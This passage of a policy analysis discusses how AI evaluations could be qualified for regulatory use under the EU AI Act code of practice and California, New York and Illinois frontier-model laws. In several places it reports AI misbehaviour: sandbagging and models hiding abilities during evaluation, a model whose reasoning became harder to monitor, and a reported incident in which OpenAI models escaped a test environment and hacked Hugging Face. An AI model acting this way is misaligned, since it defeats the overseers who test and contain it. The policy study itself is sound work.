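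- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each risk, the provider gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate". The provider then compares the results with its criteria, allowing a safety margin for error. If the risk is acceptable, the provider may proceed. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same rule covers further development and the provider's own use of the model, so it applies even to unreleased models.

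The safety margin matters a great deal when a test is short. Suppose a company's second cyber tier covers models that can complete at least half of 20 attack exercises. If the exercises are independent and equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would complete fewer than ten about 41 per cent of the time. If the company lowers the threshold to seven, it will miss such a model only about 6 per cent of the time. But if the testers' poor tools cut the model's success rate to 30 per cent, the company will miss it about 61 per cent of the time even with the lower threshold. The code therefore requires the margin to allow for weak elicitation as well as other errors.

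In this procedure, an evaluation mainly helps to show which tier a model has reached. The provider separately judges whether that tier is acceptable with certain safeguards, and must justify that judgement. A regulator could qualify a test for determining the tier without deciding whether the tier is acceptable. However, several providers would need to define the tier in the same way, which the code does not require. The FDA could hardly have qualified AIM-NASH if every drug company had scored scarring on its own scale.

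### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

The chapter requires providers to run their main evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". It divides this standard into three parts:

- Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". A provider might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and checks that the model did not train on the test questions.
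- External validity means that results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider might document how the test setting differs from the real one.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider might have outsiders repeat the test or give the AI Office the materials.

Reproducibility alone would not have caught the DeepSeek-R1 failure, because anyone who used the same output limit would probably have got the same bad scores. The code's rules on elicitation would have been more useful. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must use tools like those its users are likely to have. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging and have enough engineering support to find bugs that lower scores. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most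 evaluations.

The provider is the first to judge whether an evaluation meets this standard, usually using results from an outside evaluator as well as its own. It then explains its decision in a Model Report, which contains all relevant results, a description of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version.

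The AI Office can therefore disagree with an evaluation, but no one has to approve the evaluation beforehand. The code does leave some room for advance approval. It allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its requirements, and it lists technical evaluation standards among the ways to show reproducibility.

A qualified test would also have to meet the code's requirement for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as best, and the state of the art as something that "goes beyond best practice". If a regulator qualified a test and the whole industry adopted it, the test would become best practice, and on a literal reading it would no longer meet the requirement. The code allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk, but an authority should want very strong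 evidence before qualifying a test for that purpose.

A qualified test would be easier to use earlier in the process. During development, providers run lighter evaluations at chosen points, for example after a certain amount of training compute, and these need not meet the full standard. Providers could be required to start a full assessment immediately after a high score on a qualified test. As with flagging models for designation, errors would do little harm, because a false negative would usually only delay the full assessment, which the provider must complete before release anyway. A false negative could do more harm if the provider treats the model as similar to one it has already assessed, because it can then skip parts of the assessment.

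The code also limits how long a result can be relied on. Providers must send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. They must also update a report when new evidence seriously weakens their case that the risk is acceptable, for instance because testing methods have improved. A qualification for use under the code would need a similar review date.

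### How the AI Office can intervene

The Commission has three main powers over these decisions. The first is to request documents and information that show whether a provider complies (European Commission, *Article 91*).

Under the second power, the AI Office can test a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to check a provider's compliance when the documents it received under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can bring in independent experts and ask for access to the model.

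The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes the third power, under which the Commission "may request" a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it. "Request" is a mild verb, but the Commission lists "requiring risk mitigation measures" among its enforcement powers, alongside fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The text does not require an evaluation before a request to restrict or recall a model, although any request must be necessary and appropriate.

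An Article 92 evaluation can therefore have a definite legal consequence, but the law does not specify what score or finding would justify "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office qualified a test for this purpose and published the result that would raise such concern, providers would know the standard in advance.

The European Commission adopted the implementing act on these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August. It lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the machines that run it, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also specify a minimum speed and make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot track the tests. Commenting on the March draft, the Future of Life Institute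 (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that evaluators' access affects how rigorous a test is and how much confidence people can have in its findings.

The regulation contains no rule on which test to run once evaluators have good access to a model. It covers how the Commission chooses experts, for example, but not how those experts should elicit a model's abilities or score its answers. A provider could therefore dispute the method in every case. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus evidence. A qualified test would give the two sides less to dispute.

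A qualified test could be most useful for interim measures, which the regulation also allows. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, and it needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. A test result alone would not be enough, because the Commission would have to connect the danger to a breach, such as a failure to assess or reduce the risk. But officials under time pressure would be much better placed if they had already settled the test method.

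### The first requests for information

The AI Office has so far preferred to talk with providers. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with them a "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after its enforcement powers took effect in August.

Formal requests followed later that month. A legal briefing on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's account gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August 2026 was a Saturday.

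The Commission sent two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, one asked about model safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. A company that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

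The safety questions matter more for qualification because the answers could show the AI Office how different companies test for the same risk, which it would need to know to choose a common test. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI incidents, according to ECO's November report. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

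### What the popular benchmarks cover

The benchmarks that developers publish most often would be of little help to the AI Office. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities (things a model tends to do) that the code lists as sources of risk. The benchmarks included MMLU, a large set of exam questions; BBQ, which tests for social bias; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts.

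The team had people label 597 of the questions. It then tested three AI models against the human labelers and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched theirs most closely, to label the rest. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The team then decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the four risks and added up the questions.

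| Risk | Questions assigned to it | Share of the 194,955 | Questions on the central dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642, on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17, on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31, on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0, on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

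The large figure for manipulation is misleading. It consists mainly of 104,640 questions that the classifier linked to hallucination (making up facts) and 56,249 that it linked to bias. Ordinary exam questions counted as tests of hallucination because a model might answer them wrongly. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control concern misalignment with human intent, but Prandi and colleagues note that most of these are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

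The smaller figures have problems too. One question can fall into several categories, so the percentages in the table may count some questions more than once. The classifier labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as tests of hallucination and 1,855 as tests of reliability, which suggests that it gave the same set of labels to most of the exam. Those doubtful labels account for more than half of the CBRN total.

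The agreement scores also don't measure how well the classifier handles rare subjects. If only 17 questions in the collection concern CBRN capabilities, the sample of 597 had about a 5% chance of including any of them. The classifier may have found every such question or missed many.

The choice of benchmarks also limits what the counts can show. The survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used biosecurity tests from SecureBio, but the six benchmarks analysed did not include these or any coding benchmarks. The study is good evidence that a high score on MMLU or BBQ reveals little about the code's four risks, but it does not show that better tests for them don't exist.

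### Tests built for the four risks

Vanschoren (2025) reviewed the more specialised tests for the Joint Research Centre in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. He was also one of the three experts who proposed the basket of benchmarks for designation. He worked from the third draft of the code and focused mainly on classifying models, but he considered the same four risks as the final version.

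He describes cybersecurity as a fairly mature field. His example is CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta that draws on industry catalogues of software weaknesses and attackers' methods. However, only its tests of whether a model can attack computer systems fit a tier for cyber offence. Others measure whether an attacker can trick the model with hidden instructions.

He reports several efforts to test whether models, including ones without safety guardrails, could help someone develop CBRN weapons. Testers can ask a model difficult questions, or compare how well people do on harmless laboratory tasks with and without its help. Both measures are indirect, so the link to a real weapon would need separate evidence.

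Tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money. The test is cheap to run and repeatable, but the code covers manipulation of people, who may not give in to the same arguments as an AI model. Testers would need to check the results against experiments with human subjects before an authority could qualify a test like this.

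Loss of control also lacks mature tests. Vanschoren mentions the time horizon, a measure from the non-profit METR of the longest task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. A long horizon shows that a model can work alone, which is part of the risk, but such a model can still obey instructions. The measure is also nearing its upper limit, since METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Other parts of this risk are even harder to test. The code's definition of deception includes a model that notices an evaluation and underperforms, so a model that is good at evading oversight might also be good at hiding that ability.

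More generally, Vanschoren warns that many safety benchmarks cover very narrow subjects, and that many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He thinks the six-monthly updates proposed for the basket should probably extend to safety benchmarks, and that public bodies should help define those benchmarks. He would also keep human experts probing models for weaknesses, because a fixed set of questions cannot anticipate every danger.

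Cyber offence is therefore the best candidate for a first qualified test, because testers can watch the dangerous act in a controlled setting. If a model with specified tools breaks into a practice network that resembles a real one, that is fairly direct evidence of what it can do. A failure is weaker evidence, because poor elicitation or sandbagging could explain it.

This asymmetry favours the regulator's use of the test over the provider's. A context of use could let the AI Office treat a model's success as evidence of serious concern under Article 93, while giving no legal weight to a failure. A success could still be a false positive, for example if the practice network had much weaker defences than real ones, so the qualification would have to specify the practice network's defences. It would be much harder for a provider to justify using a failure as evidence that its model was safe.

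### Who should define the terms

Some critics object that providers have too much control over the process. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when testing can stop. The code requires them to justify some of these choices, but they also have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Two providers could therefore reach the same verdict on similar models for reasons that nobody can compare.

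Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) accepts that providers choose how much risk to tolerate, but sees a safeguard in the requirement that they choose in advance. CSET says this prevents a company from loosening its criteria just because a model it wants to release has done badly. However, the code allows providers to update their frameworks, which weakens the protection. They have to record the change, explain it and send the new version to the AI Office, so a company that loosened its criteria shortly before a release would at least leave evidence.

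There are good reasons to leave providers some freedom, since they know their models best. The code treats safety methods as an unsettled science and encourages better ones by recognising alternatives that achieve equal or superior results more efficiently. Mandatory tests could also lead companies to focus on passing them and leave other dangers unexamined. Martino Lena herself calls it "overly optimistic" to ask regulators for fixed safety standards, given how quickly the technology changes. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where companies make value judgements and require them to explain each choice.

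A voluntary qualified test would fit between these positions. Companies could keep using their own methods, as drug companies can, but would have to defend them. Those that chose the qualified test would produce results the AI Office could compare, even if they set different limits for acceptable risk.

Such a test could settle how to score a model's refusals, as one of her examples shows. When OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals to carry out dangerous requests as successes, assuming the model could do the task but had declined. This is the cautious choice, but another company could reasonably count refusals as failures, or retest a version of the model trained not to refuse. Each method would give a different score for the same ability. A context of use would have to specify one of them, as EMA specified who reads the biopsies alongside AIM-NASH.

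In her other example from OpenAI, by contrast, the company reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests might measure how much monitoring had deteriorated, but the company or the regulator would still have to decide how much deterioration to accept.

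## Deciding whether a model is close enough to one already assessed

Many new AI models are smaller, cheaper or lightly adjusted versions of a model already on the market. A full risk assessment of each one could cost a great deal and reveal little, so some EU decisions depend on how one model compares with another. The code of practice lets a provider skip certain duties for a model that is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier one. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act cover when a company that modifies someone else's model has changed it enough to take on a provider's duties.

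A regulator could qualify an evaluation for either decision. The context of use would specify how to measure the difference between two models and how large a difference matters, but not how dangerous either model is.

### The code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The rules are in the code's second appendix, which Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces in full. A provider first needs a "safe reference model", and it makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation. The reference must meet three conditions:

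- It has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that reached the market before the code's publication in July 2025 also meets this condition.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for others only if the provider has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
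- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

Under the first condition, an older model can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the code. Its time on the market is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare disasters such as an engineered pathogen.

The new model must then meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model's scores on light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities must all be no higher than the reference model's. The provider must not know of any difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

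The wording on scores is hard to apply. A model's scores must be no higher than the assessed model's "within a negligible margin of error", and providers may disregard "minor increases" that do not materially raise the risk. These phrases seem to let a slightly higher score pass. But providers must also allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which could make a slightly lower score fail.

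Some tolerance is unavoidable because scores vary by chance. If chance differences are independent and ties are rare, an exact copy of the reference model has a 97 per cent chance of scoring higher than the reference on at least one of five benchmarks.

### Which duties fall away

A provider that meets these conditions does not need to have independent external evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or to give such evaluators free access afterwards, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model is similarly safe for every risk the provider has identified, it also no longer has to update its Model Report every six months. The provider need not publish a summary of the report, so outsiders may never learn that it relied on a comparison.

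The provider must still run its own evaluations and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Model Report must justify the choice of reference and the claim of similarity, so the AI Office can challenge that justification. If the reference later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. METR (2025) gives the category its own heading in a template safety framework that companies can copy, so METR evidently expects some of them to use the category.

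The code contains another, less detailed comparison. Providers need not follow its commitment on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. The code doesn't specify how to test for inferiority, but a qualified test would be fairly easy to check because the AI Office could download the reference model and run it.

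### The compute rule for modified models

A company that fine-tunes (further trains) another company's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The European Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to its *General FAQ*.

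For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is therefore 2 × 10^25, which the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need about 23 days to reach. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that a modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The same chips would pass the higher of these thresholds in just under four days, so a modifier that lacks the information faces a much stricter rule.

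The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. Anyone whose changes exceed it has to document only those changes and the new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the rule does not apply to the original provider, whose later training counts as part of the same model's development. But under the code, that provider must update its Model Report if further training materially changes what the model can do.

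Companies can easily estimate the compute used to change a model, but compute is a weak indicator of the change's effect. A short training run on weapons-related biology could matter more than a long one on customer-service transcripts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and leave open the future use of benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding and require case-by-case assessment, so the Commission has some room to look beyond the one-third figure.

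### Measuring how much a model has changed

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest directly measuring how much a modified model's behaviour has changed. The paper, a companion to the benchmark proposal for designation, offers two measures, and they prefer the one based on capability profiles.

A capability profile gives a model's level in four broad areas defined in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*: attention and scanning, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

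Testers rate how demanding each question is in each area, and the model's level reflects how hard the questions can get before it starts to fail.

The framework then adds up the differences between the two profiles, ignoring their signs. If the four levels change by +0.3, 0, −0.1 and +0.4, the distance is 0.8. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference, here 0.4, because the sum counts every area and successive changes in the same direction add up exactly.

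This distance works for deciding whether a model is new, but it is a poor guide to whether the model is more dangerous, because a model that got worse by 0.8 is as far from the original as one that improved by 0.8. The profile can also miss a narrow change, a limitation acknowledged in the framework. For example, it might hardly change for a model that learned a great deal about nerve agents and nothing else. The profile also does not cover propensities, which the framework leaves for future work.

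The second measure, called CAPA, compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It takes the agreement between the models and corrects it for the agreement expected by chance from two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, with complete confidence, and give the same answer to 90 per cent of the questions. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for matching wrong ones, or about 0.653. CAPA is then (0.9 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71.

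CAPA can detect narrow changes if the regulator chooses narrow questions, but its value depends heavily on that choice. It can also give identical models a low score when they are unsure. If a model always gives the right option a probability of 70 per cent and each of the three wrong options 10 per cent, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0, the value for two unrelated models. A regulator therefore could not set one cut-off for every model without first checking how each original scores against itself. A simpler version, which compares only the answers the models give, avoids this problem but predicts later behaviour less well.

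The framework sets no cut-off for either measure. It says there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and leaves the decision to policymakers, who would need data on how many models each cut-off would cover.

It also reports no experiments, though it describes how to run them. Researchers would apply one method of modification at different strengths to several models and measure how much each profile changes. If compute or another easily measured indicator predicted the change well, the regulator could turn a cut-off on the profile into a cut-off on the indicator. The example uses quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, on GPT-2 and two other small, old models. Results from those models would need checking on current ones.

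The Commission's one-third rule is a cut-off of this kind, but it isn't backed by published experiments. The framework gives a reason to doubt that any single fraction would work, since some fine-tuning methods need much less compute than others.

### A context of use, with invented scores

For the code's comparison, a context of use covering cyber offence might read as follows:

The test compares one version of a new language model with one version of a named reference model that has completed the full risk assessment. The same team runs both models on the same tasks in the same month, and gives each the tools and output limits with which it performs best. The provider may skip external evaluation for cyber offence if the test shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new model's success rate is less than three percentage points above the reference model's. The result does not apply to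 other risks or to later versions of either model.

The provider would still have to meet the code's other conditions, including the one on general capabilities.

The clause about output limits is there because of DeepSeek-R1. R1 would have looked much less capable than GPT-4o under the settings that ruined its benchmark results, so a comparison using those settings for both models would have cleared it.

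In this example with invented scores, the reference model solves 40 per cent of the tasks and the new model solves 39 per cent in each of three tests of different lengths.

| Tasks | Reference solves | New model solves | Tasks only one model solves | Upper limit of the difference | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 39 | 21 | +6.5 points | No |
| 400 | 160 | 156 | 80 | +2.7 points | Yes |
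| 1,600 | 640 | 624 | 320 | +0.8 points | Yes |

The standard error for the 400-task test is the square root of 80 (about 8.9) divided by 400, or about 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.645, the usual factor for one-sided 95 per cent confidence, gives 3.7. Adding that to the observed difference of −1 gives an upper limit of about 2.7 percentage points.

The new model scores lower in every row, so a rule based only on the scores would clear it each time. With 100 tasks, though, the data are compatible with the new model being six points better. The margin matters as much as the number of tasks. If the regulator allowed a margin of two points, the 400-task test would fail as well.

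A strict margin also burdens providers, because a new model that is exactly as capable as the assessed one would pass the 400-task test only about four times in ten. Raising that to eight in ten would take nearly 1,400 tasks, if the models still disagreed on a fifth of them. A test of that size is hard to reconcile with the code's call for light-weight benchmarks, at least where each task is a long attempt to break into a network.

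### Inherited errors and small steps

Comparing two models avoids having to agree on how many solved tasks make a model dangerous. Some errors also cancel out. If a test is harder than real attacks, it is harder for both models, so the difference between them may still be informative. But the provider still has to decide how much extra capability is immaterial, so setting the three-point margin requires a little of the judgement about harm that the comparison was meant to avoid.

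The reference model's own assessment is a more serious weakness. If the testers used poor tools and wrongly cleared the reference, every model that matches it will be wrongly cleared too, without review by outside evaluators who might have noticed the error. Retesting the reference with current tools offers some protection. If it now solves far more tasks than it did originally, the provider has reason to doubt the first assessment, and the model may lose its status as a reference.

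The provider benefits if the new model scores low and the reference model scores high, so sandbagging takes a new form. The provider could spend weeks eliciting the reference model's best performance and only an afternoon on the new model. An authority would therefore need to see the elicitation records for both.

Small differences can also add up. If each new model may be up to three points better than the last and then becomes the reference for the next, the fifth could be 15 points better than the model that was assessed. The code seems to prevent this, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a similarly safe model has skipped parts of it. But the code does not explicitly bar a similarly safe model from serving as a reference, and a context of use should.

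Modified models have no such protection. The Commission's FAQ describes the one-third rule in terms of a single modification and mentions no running total. Five companies could each build on the previous one's version, using 30 per cent of the original compute each time, and none would cross the threshold, even though their combined compute would be one and a half times the original. A regulator that measured behaviour could avoid this problem by comparing every version with the original model. As with designation, it would be safest to use the comparison as a reason to look more closely at models below the compute threshold.

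## State frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed comprehensive laws on frontier models. These laws mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, whereas EU officials can test a model themselves and restrict it.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first of the three to require outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110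 to 0 in the Illinois House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

### Who must publish what

All three laws define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need about 116 days to pass the state threshold. The count includes any fine-tuning the developer does later.

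The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, its capability thresholds, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control.

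When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, and the main penalty clauses don't apply to them.

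The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, their enforcement and the Illinois audit.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents reported within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
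| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

Each state's attorney general sues for these penalties. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) lets New York's new office also write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

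### No release depends on a test result

Under all three laws, a developer has to publish a summary of its test results by the time it releases a model, but it may release the model whatever the results are.

New York and Illinois have a requirement a little like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statutes themselves require the statement to include only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The agencies can require other information, so they might ask about testing, but neither law requires them to refuse a filing because of a bad result.

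A developer can, however, create a release condition for itself. If it promises in its framework to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold until it has added safeguards, releasing the model without them breaks the law, because all three states penalise large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. A test result can then determine whether a release is legal. But the developer writes the promise itself and can change it by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2 per cent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large".

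### What an Illinois auditor decides

The audit is the most promising of these decisions for a qualified evaluation. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor must have relevant technical experience and no financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

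The audit covers a company's conduct across all its frontier models, and the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied". The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. An unfavourable opinion carries no penalty of its own, but it could lead to a lawsuit because it might describe exactly how the company departed from its framework. A wrongly favourable opinion would probably do more harm, because officials and the public would trust a company that had tested its models badly.

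Suppose a company's framework promises to test each new model for hacking ability. An auditor could check only for a record of the test, or could also check whether the test was capable of revealing the ability. The second check is much more useful, but an auditor working alone has to decide what makes a good hacking test, and another company's auditor might decide differently. A qualified evaluation would set that standard in advance.

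### A context of use for the auditor

To make this concrete, suppose the framework promises extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 10 of 200 attempts on the attack tests in Meta's CyberSecEval. The context of use that the auditor would need might say:

The auditor may rely on the attack tests in one stated version of CyberSecEval as evidence of whether the developer kept the promise in its framework to assess a model against its cyber threshold. The developer must have fixed the threshold before testing, tested the version it released with the stated tools, time limits and treatment of refusals, and kept complete logs. If the score reaches the threshold, the auditor may conclude that the promised safeguards were required. If the score is below the threshold, the auditor may conclude that the developer carried out this assessment, but not that the model is harmless. The result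 does not cover biological risk, later versions of the model, or whether the threshold was sensible.

The logs matter because a developer can make scoring mistakes when a result is close to the threshold. If it reports 7 successes and 193 failures, but three of the failures were actually successes, the true score is 10 and the safeguards were due. An auditor who rechecks 30 of the failures at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three mistakes. A 95 per cent chance would require rechecking 122. A qualification should therefore specify how many attempts the auditor rescores, and in a close case it would be simpler to rescore all of them.

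A biological evaluation would be harder to use in this way. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a benchmark of textbook virology questions measures mostly knowledge outside the definition. A laboratory comparison of people with and without the model's help would fit the definition better, provided that those without it had ordinary reference material. Because such studies are slow and expensive, an auditor could hardly repeat one and would have to rely on its records. The context of use would therefore need to specify who took part, what help each group had and how large a difference counts.

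### What the Illinois law leaves undefined

The Act requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established body of rules, but the Act doesn't specify which rules it means for AI audits. It also doesn't define substantial compliance, so an auditor has to judge whether a badly run test is a material or minor deviation from the framework.

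The Act also leaves a gap in the auditor's access. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. That clearly covers documents and probably covers test logs, but the Act does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor who suspects poor elicitation may therefore be unable to rerun the test. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises, which would make rescoring 193 attempts slow.

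The Act doesn't expressly empower anyone to fill these gaps. The emergency management agency receives the audit reports, but the Act doesn't authorise it to accredit auditors or approve their methods. New York's office can make rules, but the state's law doesn't require third-party audits. Legislators dropped that requirement from the RAISE bill before it reached the governor, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains. California's legislature has taken up verification bodies and auditors separately, in SB 813 and AB 1405.

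The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. A body that started work this month and met all of FDA's target times for qualifying a tool would finish in about July 2028, by which time some auditors might already have signed their first opinions.

### Proving that a risk statement was false

An attorney general can sue a large developer over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The court would have to compare the company's published statement with what was true, and perhaps with what the company knew. The laws also ban such statements by smaller frontier developers, but the penalties do not apply to them.

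A later test can't settle this alone. If the state's experts get a much higher hacking score than the company reported, they may have used better tools, or methods that didn't exist when the company published, and the company could argue that its statement was reasonable at the time. A qualified evaluation would help if it already existed then. A company that had run it correctly and reported the score accurately would have a strong defence. The defence would be weaker if the company had ignored the evaluation and claimed its model was safe after a few hours of testing, although using another method would not make the statement false.

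The harm from error also differs here. A false positive could make a company pay a penalty for an honest statement, so a court should want evidence besides a score, such as internal emails or unreported results. A false negative could leave a misleading statement unpunished, though the attorney general could still use other evidence to prove the case.

In a related case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which the company's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The suit claims public nuisance and "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and that its promises about safety were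 deceptive. He wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

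The dispute is about how securely OpenAI ran its tests and what it told people. The models' ability to hack is hardly in doubt, so a qualified hacking evaluation would add little to this case, but an agreed standard for containing dangerous models during a test could be very useful to both sides.

### Deciding whether to report an incident

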